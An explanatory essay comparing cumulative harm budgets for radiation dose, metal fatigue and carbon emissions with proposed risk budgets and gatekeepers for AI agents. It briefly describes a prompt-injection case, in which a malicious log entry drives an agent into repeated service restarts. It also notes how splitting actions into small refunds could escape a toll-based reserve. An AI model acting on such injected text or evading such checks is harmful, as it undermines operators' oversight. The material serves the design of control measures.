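# Additivity in cumulative harm budgets: radiation dose, metal fatigue, carbon emissions and AI

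## What a cumulative budget assumes about harm

A cumulative budget caps the total of many small exposures over a period or a lifetime. Such budgets limit the radiation dose a worker may receive, the load cycles a metal part may carry, and, in climate policy, carbon dioxide emissions. In 2026 several researchers proposed similar budgets for the actions of AI systems. Any such budget assumes that the total predicts the harm, which can be true in one field and false in another.

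An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions with tools, such as looking up a customer's order, issuing a refund and sending a confirmation email. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) lists database changes, refunds, payments and legal emails among the actions that matter for risk, because software cannot reverse them by itself. A gatekeeper is a separate checker that approves or refuses each action an agent proposes. Suppose a gatekeeper approves a thousand actions in a day, each with an estimated 1-in-100,000 chance of serious harm. Each approval looks reasonable on its own, but the estimates add up to 1 percent, and a cautious operator proposes stopping the agent whenever the day's sum reaches that level. The practical question is whether that 1 percent measures anything.

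Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the founding document of a programme at the British research agency ARIA, uses "gatekeeper" in a more demanding sense, for a system that has to prove an upper bound on the probability that an agent's actions have significantly unsafe consequences. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* aims for a context-dependent bound that a guardrail would compute while the AI is running. The ARIA programme has since changed course. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 (May 2026), judges a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely and moves the effort towards verification tools and the resilience of society. Still, once every action has a risk figure, someone will want to add the figures up.

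*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a number on the risk of each access, keeping a running total and comparing it with a limit set for the task. The working system instead keeps three separate counts: tool calls, calls that change data or reach a third party, and tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). By default, each limit is the 95th percentile of past harmless runs. The system therefore adds up activity, and its limits can flag an abnormal run without anyone knowing how much harm the two-hundredth call does. On the hardest of four security benchmarks, the full system cut the success rate of attacks from 38.7 to 16.5 percent. This is decent evidence that the counts and the system's other rules together defend against attacks, but it is no evidence that harm rises in proportion to the count.

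### Exposure, harm and the appeal of totals

Exposure is the measured quantity that a budget adds up. Harm is the outcome people want to avoid, such as a cancer, a cracked axle, a hotter climate or an emptied account. The budget limits harm only by limiting exposure.

Regulators accept this indirectness because totals are convenient. A badge on a worker's coat can measure radiation dose today, but any resulting cancer may take decades to appear. An inspector can enforce a dose limit by comparing two numbers, without a theory of cancer. An authority can also divide a total between people or years. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, recommends that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year averaged over five years, with at most 50 in any single year. (The millisievert is a unit of dose weighted for the type of radiation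 and the organs it reaches.) A worker who receives 40 millisieverts this year can stay within the average by receiving less in later years. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, a July 2026 proposed rule from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, would similarly let workers exceed certain annual limits as long as they stayed within multi-year ones.

Trades like these make sense only if 40 millisieverts this year and 15 in each of the next four do about as much harm as 20 a year for five years. That is a claim about biology, and it is one of three claims that people often fail to distinguish.

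### Three assumptions

Path-independence means that harm depends only on the total exposure, not on its order, timing or rate. If D is the total exposure and H is the harm, then H = f(D) for some function f.

Proportionality means that f is a straight line through zero, H = kD, so each unit of exposure adds the same harm k no matter how many came before.

The remaining assumption is that sources do not interact. A budget often covers several kinds of exposure, which can be added into one total only if a unit from each source counts the same regardless of the amounts from the others. For amounts x₁ and x₂ from two sources, the total is D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for the continual estimation of AI risk, defines the allowable risk of an AI system as the sum of three allowances, for its datasets, hardware and models. That formula is sound only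 if a flaw in the data is equally dangerous whichever model is trained on it. If the same flaw is more dangerous in a more capable model, the system can exceed its allowable risk even when all three components stay within their allowances.

A cap on the total assumes path-independence and no interaction. If both hold, harm is a function f(D) of the total D. As long as f never falls when D rises, keeping D below a limit also keeps harm below a limit, whatever the curve's exact shape. Proportionality is needed only to treat every unit as equally harmful, or to calculate the total harm by summing what each exposure would do alone.

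Seshadri (2020) argues in *Cumulative emissions accounting of greenhouse gases due to path independence* that a carbon budget requires only path-independence, meaning that the graph of warming against cumulative emissions is about the same for every emissions pathway. Warming is also roughly proportional to cumulative emissions. Proportionality implies path-independence, but a path-independent graph can be curved. Even if it were, higher emissions in early decades would still require correspondingly lower ones later.

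Radiation protection uses both kinds of rule. The dose limit is a cap, but for 50 years American facilities have also had to keep doses below that limit "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). Reducing a dose that is already far below the limit is worthwhile only if the remaining dose still does harm, which must be true if harm is proportional to dose but which a cap alone does not require. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now proposes to drop ALARA and leave the dose limits unchanged. It objects to costly efforts to reduce very low doses, where the data cannot distinguish a small risk from none. Whether or not the proposal is wise, it is coherent, because the dose limit does not depend on ALARA.

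### Five exposures under three rules

Suppose there are five exposures of 20 units each, 100 units in all, and three possible rules for converting the running total into points of harm. Under the proportional rule, each unit adds one point. Under the threshold rule, there is no harm until the running total reaches 50, and each unit after that adds one point. Under the squared rule, harm is the running total squared and then divided by 100.

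| Rule | One exposure alone | Sum of the five taken alone | True harm of all five | Harm added by each in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 20 | 100 | 100 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Threshold at 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0, 0, 10, 20, 20 |
| Square of the total | 4 | 20 | 100 | 4, 12, 20, 28, 36 |

Only the proportional rule makes harm additive, meaning that the total harm equals the sum of what each exposure would cause alone. Under the threshold rule, an assessor who looked at the five exposures one at a time would find no harm in any of them and miss the harm they cause together. Under the squared rule, the assessor would find a fifth of the total harm. The error under the squared rule grows with the number of exposures. For n equal exposures, the total harm is n times the sum of the separate harms, so a gatekeeper that judged a thousand equal actions one at a time would underestimate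 their total harm by a factor of a thousand.

Yet a cap works under all three rules. A regulator who will tolerate 36 points of harm should set the cap at 36 units under the proportional rule, 86 under the threshold rule and 60 under the squared rule. The regulator has to know which rule holds to set the right cap, but after that it doesn't matter how the units arrive. A flat charge per unit, however, would hide the fact that under the squared rule the fifth exposure does nine times as much harm as the first.

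A threshold is a level of exposure below which a given harm does not occur. In the example, the threshold applies to the running total, so a cap just under 50 prevents the harm entirely. Du and colleagues describe a roughly similar AI case, in which a malicious entry in a log file induces an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but enough restarts keep the service down.

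Suppose instead that the threshold of 50 applied to each exposure separately, as it might for a body that heals completely in between. Five exposures of 20 would then do nothing, while a single exposure of 100 would do 50 points. The total is the same and the harm is different, so the total has stopped being a guide. Chen builds something like a separate threshold into a budget for AI agents. A gate charges each risky action a toll against a reserve that runs down, but a refund below a fixed size carries no toll. On that rule alone, any number of small refunds would leave the reserve untouched, though the money would be just as gone. (Chen refers to a companion paper for a "no-splitting property", which is presumably meant to close this sort of gap.)

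A sequence effect is a change in harm when the same exposures come in a different order or at a different rate. The healing body is one example, but order can matter even where nothing heals. Suppose the proportional rule holds, except that any exposure above 50 units weakens the victim so that every later unit counts double. If 100 units are split into one exposure of 60 and two of 20, the harm is 100 points when the large exposure comes last and 60 + 40 + 40 = 140 when it comes first. The total exposure is the same in both cases, so no function of the total can give both figures.

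Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, expect effects of this kind when people use AI systems for a long time. For instance, a request for personal information may be more persuasive after trust has developed. They reason from research on social media in a position paper and offer the mechanism as something to investigate. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) provides a more mechanical example. It gives each of 100 office tools a risk tier but also hides the email-sending tool from the agent until an earlier step has confirmed the recipient. Sending the message carries a different risk before and after that step, so a single fixed score for "send email" could not be right in both cases.

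Synergy is harm from two or more exposures together that exceeds what a stated rule of addition predicts, so the same harm can count as synergy under one rule and not under another. Under the squared rule, the five exposures together do 100 points of harm, while their separate harms add up to 20. There is synergy if the stated rule is to add the harms, which predicts 20, but not if it is to add the exposures and read the harm off the curve, which predicts 100.

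Only a failure of the second prediction is serious for a cap. Suppose sources A and B each do one point of harm per unit when alone, but 50 units of A and 50 of B together do 150 points. Since 100 units of A alone do 100 points, the same total can do different amounts of harm, and the budget has to track the mixture as well. Li and colleagues give a plausible AI example, in which details that a user shares for separate tasks can reveal more once someone combines them.

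*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that the law should prohibit AI agents from taking thousands or millions of actions in sequence, because nobody can be sure that such long sequences are safe, even if each action is harmless and a few together are low in risk. This concern is consistent with harm that begins once the running total passes a threshold, harm that rises steeply with the total, or synergy, where particular actions are more harmful in combination. Limiting the number of actions is a reasonable response to the first two, but a poor response to synergy, because two badly matched actions may be enough to cause harm.

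### Three totals with a measured link to harm

Radiation dose, metal fatigue and carbon emissions each have a number, estimated from data, that converts exposure into harm, but a count of tool calls has no such number.

The linear no-threshold (LNT) model is the assumption that added cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose down to zero: added risk = αD, where D is the dose and α the risk per unit of dose. It has no single originator, but grew out of research on radiation and mutation from the late 1920s onward. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) built a linear assumption into its 1977 recommendations, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1991 standards on the LNT model because there was no convincing evidence of a threshold. The model supports annual and multi-year dose limits, and the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable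 (ALARA).

The Palmgren-Miner rule predicts when metal will break under repeated loads, none of which would break it alone. Arvid Palmgren of the bearing maker SKF published the method for ball bearings in 1924, and Milton Miner extended it to metal fatigue in general in 1945 (Garic 2023, *FFS Forum*). If a part survives N₁ cycles at one load and N₂ at another, then n₁ and n₂ cycles use up the fractions n₁/N₁ and n₂/N₂ of its life, and the rule predicts failure when the damage sum, n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …, reaches 1. A steel that lasts 40,000 cycles at a given stress has thus used a quarter of its life after 10,000. The rule supports a lifetime budget for a part, which engineers retire before the sum reaches 1. It combines two of the shapes in the table, because damage grows in proportion to the cycles at each load while the harm, a break, occurs only at a threshold.

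The transient climate response to cumulative carbon emissions (TCRE) is the warming per unit of carbon dioxide emitted, so that warming = TCRE × E, where E is all the carbon dioxide that people have emitted since preindustrial times. Seshadri credits two 2009 papers, by Allen and colleagues and by Matthews and colleagues, with finding that warming is proportional to cumulative emissions. This proportionality supports the use of a carbon budget, the amount that the world can still emit before warming passes a chosen level. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* puts the remaining budget for an even chance of staying under 1.5 °C at around 130 billion tonnes. Emissions from fossil fuels and land use were 42.2 billion tonnes in 2025, so the budget would last about three years at that rate.

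## Why each of the three totals could predict harm

Radiation dose, the damage sum and cumulative carbon emissions all enter linear formulas, but for different reasons. The LNT model follows from the way radiation reaches cells, if cells respond independently. The Palmgren-Miner rule began as an assumption about energy. The TCRE is roughly constant because several nonlinear responses happen to offset one another. These reasons also indicate where each rule is likely to fail.

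### Radiation as a count of hits

Cancer is common and a small dose of radiation adds little to it, so studies of patients and workers cannot show whether risk stays proportional to dose at the lowest doses. *Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation* (Brenner, Doll and colleagues, 2003) gives an example in which 500 people are enough to measure the effect of 1,000 millisieverts. If risk is proportional to dose, measuring the effect of 100 millisieverts would take 50,000 people, and 10 millisieverts about 5 million. Much below 10 millisieverts, the case for proportionality has to come from physics and cell biology.

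X-rays and gamma rays do most of their damage by knocking electrons out of atoms. Each freed electron travels through the tissue and leaves a track of damaged molecules. A lower dose of the same radiation produces fewer tracks, but each track does as much damage. The National Research Council's *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (2006) estimates that 5 milligrays produce about one electron track per cell on average. (The milligray measures absorbed energy per unit of mass, and for X-rays and gamma rays one milligray equals one millisievert.) Each track damages five to ten of the bases in the cell's DNA, and about one track in four breaks both strands.

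Tracks land at random, so the number that cross a given cell nucleus follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events.

| Average tracks per nucleus | Nuclei with none | Nuclei with one | Nuclei with two or more | Share of crossed nuclei with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 81.9% | 16.4% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.02% | 1% |

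At an average of 0.2 tracks per nucleus, fewer than one nucleus in fifty has more than one track. Cutting the dose by another factor of ten leaves about a ninth as many damaged cells, nearly all of them hit by exactly one track.

The LNT model follows from assuming that each track has the same small chance p of starting a cancer, whatever the other tracks do. Let K be the number of cells at risk and d₁ the dose that gives an average of one track per nucleus. A dose D produces an average of KD/d₁ tracks, so the expected number of cancers is KpD/d₁, or αD with α = Kp/d₁. The chance of at least one cancer is 1 − e^(−αD), which is almost exactly αD when the risk is small. For example, when αD is 1 percent, the exact figure is 0.995 percent. The derivation does not use the order or timing of the tracks, so the predicted risk is path-independent as well as proportional to dose.

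If instead a cancer could start only when two tracks crossed the same nucleus, a tenfold cut in dose would reduce the risk about a hundredfold, because the share of such nuclei falls with the square of the dose. The linear-quadratic dose model, αD + βD², allows for both routes. According to the National Research Council, α in theory represents damage from single tracks and β represents damage from pairs.

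This reasoning gives the shape of the line below a dose with a known risk, but it cannot establish that risk, which has to come from human data. *Estimating radiation-induced cancer risks at very low doses* (Brenner and Sachs, 2006) takes its starting point from British children whose mothers had X-rays during pregnancy. Among those born between 1958 and 1961, the average fetal dose was about 6 milligrays, and the odds of dying of childhood cancer were 23 percent higher than for other children (95 percent confidence interval, 4 to 48 percent).

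Tubiana and colleagues, who summarised a French Academy of Sciences report critical of the LNT model, objected to this starting point. They doubted that the X-rays had caused the cancers and questioned whether a result for fetuses applies after birth. Brenner and Sachs answer the first objection by citing a detailed review by Doll and Wakeford, which found strong evidence against bias as an explanation. They answer the second only by saying that the critics give no convincing reason why a dose that causes cancer before birth would cause none afterwards. That is a fair reply to the idea that the risk drops to zero, but the slope α could still be quite different in adults.

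Tubiana and colleagues also argued that 6 milligrays means about ten hits per nucleus, while Brenner and Sachs used measurements to put it at about one for the X-rays in question. Published figures vary a good deal because they depend on the energy of the rays and the size of the nucleus. *Health Risks* gives one track per nucleus for every 5 milligrays, whereas *Importance of Engaging in Dialogue with the Population after a Nuclear Accident* gives roughly one for every milligray. *The Response of Living Organisms to Low Radiation Environment* describes a strict definition of a low dose as an average of 0.2 tracks per nucleus, which it puts at only 0.2 milligrays. The ICRP uses "low dose" for anything up to 100 millisieverts, and on these figures a dose at that limit means 20 to 100 tracks per nucleus, or more.

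So the claim that each cell takes at most one hit is false over most of the range that regulators call low. Even at an average of one track per nucleus, 42 percent of the crossed nuclei have two or more. The argument still holds if several tracks in one nucleus act separately, which is a weaker and more plausible requirement than single hits. Brenner and colleagues rely on this, reasoning that at 10 milligrays the few tracks in a nucleus are so far apart that they are very unlikely to damage the DNA jointly.

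Damaged cells must also act independently. If a cancer grows from one damaged cell and the others make little difference, ten times fewer damaged cells means ten times less risk. Healthy neighbours may influence that cell's fate without changing this straight-line relation. The relation breaks down if damaged cells influence one another, which they could do even if each has only one track, because a tissue at the starting dose contains a great many of them.

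In the bystander effect, a damaged cell sends signals that can harm neighbours which no track has crossed. Once all the susceptible neighbours have received the signal, further hits add less, so risk climbs steeply at first and then flattens. A straight line drawn down from a higher dose would then underestimate the risk at very low doses. Laboratory evidence for the effect is extensive for alpha particles, which leave much denser tracks, but more limited for X-rays. Tubiana and colleagues expected cooperation between cells to have the opposite effect on risk, with tissues suppressing small amounts of damage more effectively than large amounts. Brenner and Sachs answer that too little is known about such interactions to say whether they put the risk above or below a straight line, or by how much. This uncertainty is a good reason not to replace the LNT model with a particular curve, but it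 also means that the model could either overestimate or underestimate the risk at very low doses.

The chance p must also stay the same, so the body's defences must work equally well at every dose. The French report proposed that at a few millisieverts the body eliminates all the damaged cells, which would create a threshold. Brenner and Sachs point out that people always carry precancerous cells that no defence has removed, and that immune systems sometimes overlook small groups of tumour cells while rejecting larger ones. They add that most cancers descend from a single cell, so a defence that always destroyed small groups of abnormal cells would prevent nearly all cancer, with or without radiation. This last argument rules out a perfect defence, but not a partial one that weakens as the dose rises, which would bend the line without producing a threshold.

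DNA repair can change too. A first dose of 5 to 100 milligrays sometimes makes cells less sensitive to a larger dose that follows, perhaps by stimulating repair. Brenner and colleagues report that this protection lasts only 4 to 48 hours. By the National Research Council's figure, a worker who receives 20 millisieverts spread evenly over a year gets about four tracks per nucleus, or one every three months. The protection would usually lapse before the same cell received another track, but it might not if the whole 20 millisieverts arrived within a day.

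A few cancers probably have a threshold, so the LNT model holds at best for most cancers. Sarcomas, which arise in connective tissue, are rare after low doses. After radiotherapy they appear in or near tissue that received more than 50 grays (50,000 milligrays) but not in distant organs that received little radiation. Brenner and colleagues suggest that connective-tissue cells, which normally do not divide, may start dividing only after a large dose. If so, each track would have no effect until many others had arrived, but the derivation assumes that tracks act independently.

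### Fatigue as a shared measure of life used

Metal fatigue has no equivalent of radiation's single track. Each load cycle acts on the same piece of metal as every cycle before it, and there is no reason to expect the ten-thousandth cycle to act independently of the first. The Palmgren-Miner rule therefore needs a different justification.

Miner, in *Cumulative Damage in Fatigue*, assumed that damage is related to the net work a specimen absorbs, meaning the energy that the loading leaves behind in the metal. The simplest way to turn this into the rule is to suppose that a specimen breaks after absorbing a fixed amount of work W, the same at every load, and that all cycles at a given load contribute equally. If the specimen survives N₁ cycles at the first load, each of them contributes W/N₁. Each cycle at a second load contributes W/N₂. After n₁ cycles at one load and n₂ at the other, the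 specimen has absorbed

W × (n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂),

and it breaks when this equals W, that is, when the damage sum reaches 1. Further loads add further terms, which gives the general form D = Σ nᵢ/Nᵢ. (D stands for damage here, not dose.) W cancels, so an engineer never has to measure it. Counting the cycles that fresh specimens survive at each load is enough.

Suppose a part lasts 40,000 cycles at a low load and 10,000 at a high one. Each high-load cycle then contributes as much work as four low-load cycles. After 20,000 low-load cycles, half the work needed for failure remains, and 5,000 high-load cycles supply it. The total is the same if the high-load cycles come first.

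Neither supposition follows from the laws of mechanics. A gently loaded part need not absorb the same total work before breaking as a heavily loaded one, and the last cycle at a given load need not absorb as much as the first. Miner proposed the idea as a hypothesis and tested it on an aluminium alloy, with several types of specimen and combinations of loads. Acceptance of the rule has always depended on such tests and on its convenience. Hectors and De Waele (2021) write in *Cumulative Damage and Life Prediction Models for High-Cycle Fatigue of Metals* that it became the industry standard because it is simple, and that the main European and British design standards for steel structures include it.

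The rule can be right even if Miner's assumption of equal contributions is wrong. Damage can grow slowly for most of a part's life and accelerate towards the end, as long as it follows the same curve at every load.

To see why, let r = n/N be the fraction of life used at a single constant load, and let damage be g(r), which rises steadily from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1, the point of failure. Assume that g is the same at every load and that the part's past affects its future only through its current damage.

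Run the part for n₁ cycles at the first load. Its damage is now g(n₁/N₁). Switch to the second load. The part is in the same condition as one that has spent its whole history at the second load and has reached the same damage. Since g never takes the same value twice, that other part must have used the same fraction of its life, n₁/N₁. Another n₂ cycles bring the fraction to n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ and the damage to

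g(n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂).

The same step works for a third load and any after it. Failure occurs when g equals 1, which happens only when the damage sum equals 1, so the failure condition doesn't depend on the shape of g.

If g(r) = r³, the part from the earlier example has used half its life after 20,000 low cycles but has only 0.125 of the damage that breaks it. On the high-load curve, damage of 0.125 also corresponds to half a life, or 5,000 cycles, so 5,000 more high-load cycles break the part. The Palmgren-Miner rule is therefore exactly right, even though seven-eighths of the damage occurs in the second half of the part's life.

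A curved damage law is easy to apply wrongly. Hectors and De Waele give a formula by Marco and Starkey that raises each life fraction to a power and adds the results, and they describe Miner's rule as the special case in which every power is 1. If every power is 3 and the formula is read literally, two half-lives at the same load contribute 0.125 each, so a part that should have just failed has total damage of only 0.25. Splitting the record of a constant load into two entries would then appear to extend the part's life. Damage has to carry over from one stage to the next along the curve, as in the proof. Miner's rule then holds for any power, as long as it is the same at every load. Hashin (1980), in *A Reinterpretation of the Palmgren-Miner Rule for Fatigue Life Prediction*, also treats the rule as a special case of a more general theory of cumulative damage.

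The rule therefore needs a single number that describes the part's condition, and one curve that relates this number to the life fraction at every load. It should fail where either is missing. If the curve depends on the load, for instance because high loads start cracks early in a part's life and low loads start them late, the order of loading will matter. A single number may also not fully describe the metal's condition. For example, a heavy load can permanently deform the metal around the tip of a crack, and so change the effect of the next, lighter load there.

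The rule can also undercount damage from very small loads. Many steels have an endurance limit, a stress below which a fresh specimen appears to last indefinitely. N is then infinite and n/N is zero, so the rule counts even a billion such cycles as harmless. Yet a load too small to start a crack may still lengthen an existing one. Hectors and De Waele describe two common remedies, which both extend the curve of stress against life below the limit so that small cycles use up some life. Engineers can't derive this correction from life tests on undamaged specimens, because those tests don't measure how a cracked part responds to small loads.

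### Carbon as a balance of curves

Carbon dioxide poses the opposite problem from radiation because its effects are not independent. Each tonne enters an atmosphere and an ocean that earlier tonnes have changed, and each step between emissions and warming is nonlinear. The puzzle is why the relation between total emissions and warming is nearly linear.

With E for cumulative emissions, the TCRE splits into two factors:

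warming/E = (carbon left in the air/E) × (warming/carbon left in the air).

The first factor is the airborne fraction, the share of all past emissions that the oceans, plants and soils have not absorbed. The second is how strongly the climate responds to the carbon that remains in the air. This second factor can usefully be split into the forcing per unit of carbon and the warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the extra energy that the added gas traps, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface.

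Forcing rises roughly with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Before industrialisation the concentration was about 280 parts per million. Adding 100 parts per million produces 44 percent of the forcing of a doubling. The next 100 produce 34 percent, and the 100 after that 27 percent. The average forcing per added part per million is about 21 percent lower over all 300 than over the first 100. If nothing else changed, each further tonne of emissions would cause less warming than the one before.

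Two other changes have the opposite effect. As carbon dioxide accumulates, the oceans and the land absorb a smaller share of it, so the airborne fraction rises. The ocean also takes less heat into deep water as warming proceeds, so a given forcing warms the surface more. In the example above, the product of the airborne fraction and the warming per unit of forcing would have to rise by about 26 percent to keep warming proportional to emissions. Rises of 11 percent in one and 13 percent in the other would be enough.

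Seshadri calls this cancellation approximate and notes that strict proportionality holds only over a narrow range of cumulative emissions. He also argues that researchers can show that the curves offset each other but can't explain why the Earth has curves that do. On this view, a constant TCRE is a fact about the Earth in a particular range of conditions, and a somewhat different ocean could have made warming nonlinear in cumulative emissions.

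Path-independence, which is all that a carbon budget needs, has a firmer basis. Seshadri treats warming T as a function of cumulative emissions M (the E of the formula above), the airborne fraction r and the time t. Over a short interval, warming changes by approximately

ΔT = (∂T/∂M)ΔM + (∂T/∂r)Δr + (∂T/∂t)Δt.

The three terms give the effects of new emissions, a change in the airborne fraction, and the passage of time. Time matters because the deep ocean takes centuries to respond. If the first term is much larger than the other two, warming depends almost entirely on M, and different emissions pathways produce nearly the same graph of warming against M.

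The first two terms can be compared by their percentage changes. The excess carbon dioxide in the air equals cumulative emissions, M, times the airborne fraction, r. Suppose M grows by 2 percent in a year while r falls by 0.2 percent. The excess then grows by about 1.8 percent, so someone who looked only at cumulative emissions would overestimate the growth by about a tenth. Seshadri makes the same comparison using timescales. At these rates M takes about 50 years to change substantially and r about 500, and path-independence requires the ratio of the first to the second, here 0.1, to be small. The ocean's slow response multiplies this ratio by a factor that is below 1 for carbon dioxide, so the condition still holds.

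An old tonne of carbon dioxide has had longer to warm the deep ocean than a new one, but Seshadri's earlier work found that this does not destroy path-independence. A stronger slow response makes the third term larger, but it also makes warming more sensitive to cumulative emissions, so the first term grows too.

This condition does not depend on the shape of the forcing curve. Whether forcing rose with the logarithm of concentration, with its square root or linearly, the graph of warming against emissions would be nearly the same for every pathway. Path-independence depends on some quantities changing much more slowly than others, not on curves that happen to offset each other, as proportionality does. Seshadri therefore finds path-independence in a wider range of models, including very simple ones.

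The same condition indicates where a budget stops working. As annual emissions approach zero, M hardly changes, and its timescale grows without limit. Any further change in temperature then depends on the airborne fraction and the slow ocean, and cumulative emissions are little help in predicting either. Seshadri's argument covers only periods when net emissions are positive, so it doesn't show that a budget would work if people removed more carbon dioxide than they emitted.

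A gas that breaks down quickly fails the test for a different reason. Suppose people emit 10 units a year of a gas with an atmospheric lifetime of 10 years. The excess in the air levels off near 100 units, where breakdown matches emissions. It is practically the same after 500 years as after 50, although cumulative emissions are ten times higher. A cap on annual emissions would control the concentration of such a gas, and a cumulative cap would be nearly meaningless. Seshadri finds that path-independence is a good approximation when emissions rise and fall over a period no longer than roughly the lifetime of the gas. Gases that last several decades and whose emissions began recently, such as some refrigerants, may therefore suit a cumulative budget for now, but not if emissions continue long enough.

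### Where each rule should break

Radiation tracks are more likely to act independently at lower doses, because they are sparser. The LNT model should therefore fail first at high doses and high dose rates, where tracks crowd together in space or time and repair may not keep up. Unusually for a scientific rule, this justifies extrapolating to doses so low that nobody can collect enough data. However, cooperation between damaged cells could distort the linear relationship between dose and harm even at the lowest doses.

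Miner's postulate has no comparable safe region. An engineer can't tell from the damage sum whether a combination of loads shares a damage curve, and so must rely on tests of similar cases when applying the rule to a new alloy or a new pattern of loads. Failures should show up whenever large and small loads alternate, even if the total is modest.

For carbon, the risk is that the warming per tonne of CO2 emitted (the TCRE) changes at the edges of the range that climate models have explored. If the land sink weakened, for example, the airborne fraction would rise without a matching change in the forcing curve, and the TCRE would rise too. The remaining budget would shrink, but the order of emissions would start to matter only if the airborne fraction changed quickly compared with cumulative emissions, or by different amounts on different pathways.

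## Laboratory tests that change the order or rate of exposure

The most direct test of path-independence is to keep the total exposure fixed and change only its order or rate. Nobody can do this with the atmosphere, but laboratories have done it with metal and living cells for decades. In metal fatigue, the order of the loads often matters greatly. With radiation, the dose rate usually matters more than the order, and the effect of the rate shrinks as the dose falls.

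### Two blocks of load

In a two-block test, an engineer first measures how many cycles identical specimens survive at a high load and at a low one. The engineer then runs a fresh specimen at one load for part of its life, switches to the other load, and counts the cycles until it breaks. The Palmgren-Miner rule predicts a damage sum of 1 at failure, whichever load comes first.

The sum is usually below 1 when the high load comes first and above 1 when the low load comes first. Manson and Halford describe this as the usual finding in *Re-examination of Cumulative Fatigue Damage Analysis*, drawing on many two-block tests from their own laboratories. In one series, the first load was a stress of about 690 megapascals in each direction, at which the median specimen lasted 22,000 cycles. They ran groups of new specimens for various fractions of that life, then measured how long the survivors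 lasted at other stresses.

The size of the effect varies widely. Meggiolaro (2017) reports that Miner gave 0.7 to 2.2 as typical sums for tests with blocks or random loads, whereas a 1967 textbook by Juvinall gives 0.18 to 23 for ordered blocks. At the bottom of Juvinall's range, a part breaks after only 18 percent of the life predicted by the rule.

One explanation for the effect of order is that damage follows different curves at different loads. If the curve were the same at every load, order could not matter. In Marco and Starkey's formula, damage at a constant load is D = (n/N)^x, with a different exponent x for each load. Suppose x is 1.5 at the high load and 3 at the low load. Damage then builds up earlier in life at the high load.

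Half a life at the high load produces damage of 0.5^1.5 = 0.354. A specimen that carried only the low load would reach the same damage after 0.354^(1/3) = 0.707 of its life. The part therefore has 0.293 of a low-load life left, and it breaks at a damage sum of 0.5 + 0.293 = 0.79.

If the part instead spends half a life at the low load first, the damage is 0.5³ = 0.125, equal to the damage from 0.125^(1/1.5) = 0.25 of a life at the high load. Three-quarters of a high-load life remains, so the part breaks when the life fractions add up to 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25.

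Marco and Starkey did not specify how x depends on the load, so their formula predicts nothing until someone measures the exponents. Manson and Halford filled this gap with a formula fitted to two-block data. After a fraction n₁/N₁ of a life at the first load, the fraction left at the second is

n₂/N₂ = 1 − (n₁/N₁)^p, where p = (N₁/N₂)^0.4.

The value of p depends only on the ratio of the two lives. If specimens last 1,000 cycles at the high load and 100,000 at the low load, p is 0.158 when the high load comes first and 6.31 when the low load comes first.

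| Loading | Damage sum at failure, exponents of 1.5 and 3 | Damage sum at failure, lives of 1,000 and 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Half a life at high load, then low load | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half a life at low load, then high load | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| Even mix of both loads | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Worst possible order | 0.75 | 0.41 |

In the even mix, the loads alternate in very short runs and use up life at the same pace. Mixing brings the sum close to 1 when the damage curves are fairly similar, but not when they are very different. The worst order starts with the high load, because early damage builds up faster at that load than at the low one. It switches to the low load once the low load does more damage per fraction of life used. With exponents of 1.5 for the high load and 3 for the low load, the switch comes after a quarter of a high-load life.

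A budget can still work when the order of exposure matters, if tests establish how damaging the worst order is. On the curves with exponents of 1.5 and 3, a cap of 0.75 would protect a part against every possible sequence of the two loads. However, a part with the most favourable history would be retired with 40 percent of its life unused.

Finding the worst order is harder in practice. If a part would last 1,000 cycles at the high load and 100,000 at the low load, the formula predicts that using 1 percent of the high-load life would use up 48 percent of the low-load life. Manson and Halford thought this steep initial drop in remaining life was probably unrealistic. They had mostly tested larger first blocks, and they later added a second term to the formula to make the drop less steep.

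### How one load changes the effect of the next

Different damage curves cannot explain every measured sum. With two loads, each can use up at most one whole life as damage rises from zero to failure, so no pair of curves gives a sum above 2. A sum near 23 means that some loads made later ones less harmful.

Large load peaks can change how much damage later cycles do by reducing residual stress, the stress that remains in metal without an external load. A weld shrinks as it cools and leaves the steel around it in tension. Zhang and Maddox (2009), in *Investigation of Fatigue Damage to Welded Joints under Variable Amplitude Loading Spectra*, measured an average residual stress of 281 megapascals in one type of joint, about two-thirds of the stress at which the steel permanently deforms. The average was 76 megapascals in a joint that had gone through less than 1 percent of its fatigue life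 under loading that included large peaks. Later cycles then act on metal under much less tension, which tends to slow cracking.

A heavy pull can also stretch the metal at a notch so far that the surrounding metal squeezes it when the load comes off. This compression protects the notch against later, smaller pulls. A heavy push can instead leave the notch in tension. Two overloads of the same size can therefore change a part's remaining life in opposite directions, but a damage sum based only on the size of each cycle gives the same result for both.

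Crack closure, which Elber described in 1970, works in a similar way once a crack exists. An overload stretches the metal ahead of the crack tip. As the crack grows through this stretched zone, its two faces press together before the load has fallen to its minimum. Part of the next pull then reopens the crack without lengthening it. If growth per cycle rises with the cube of the stress range over which the crack is open, and closure reduces that range by a fifth, growth falls to 0.8³, or about half its former rate.

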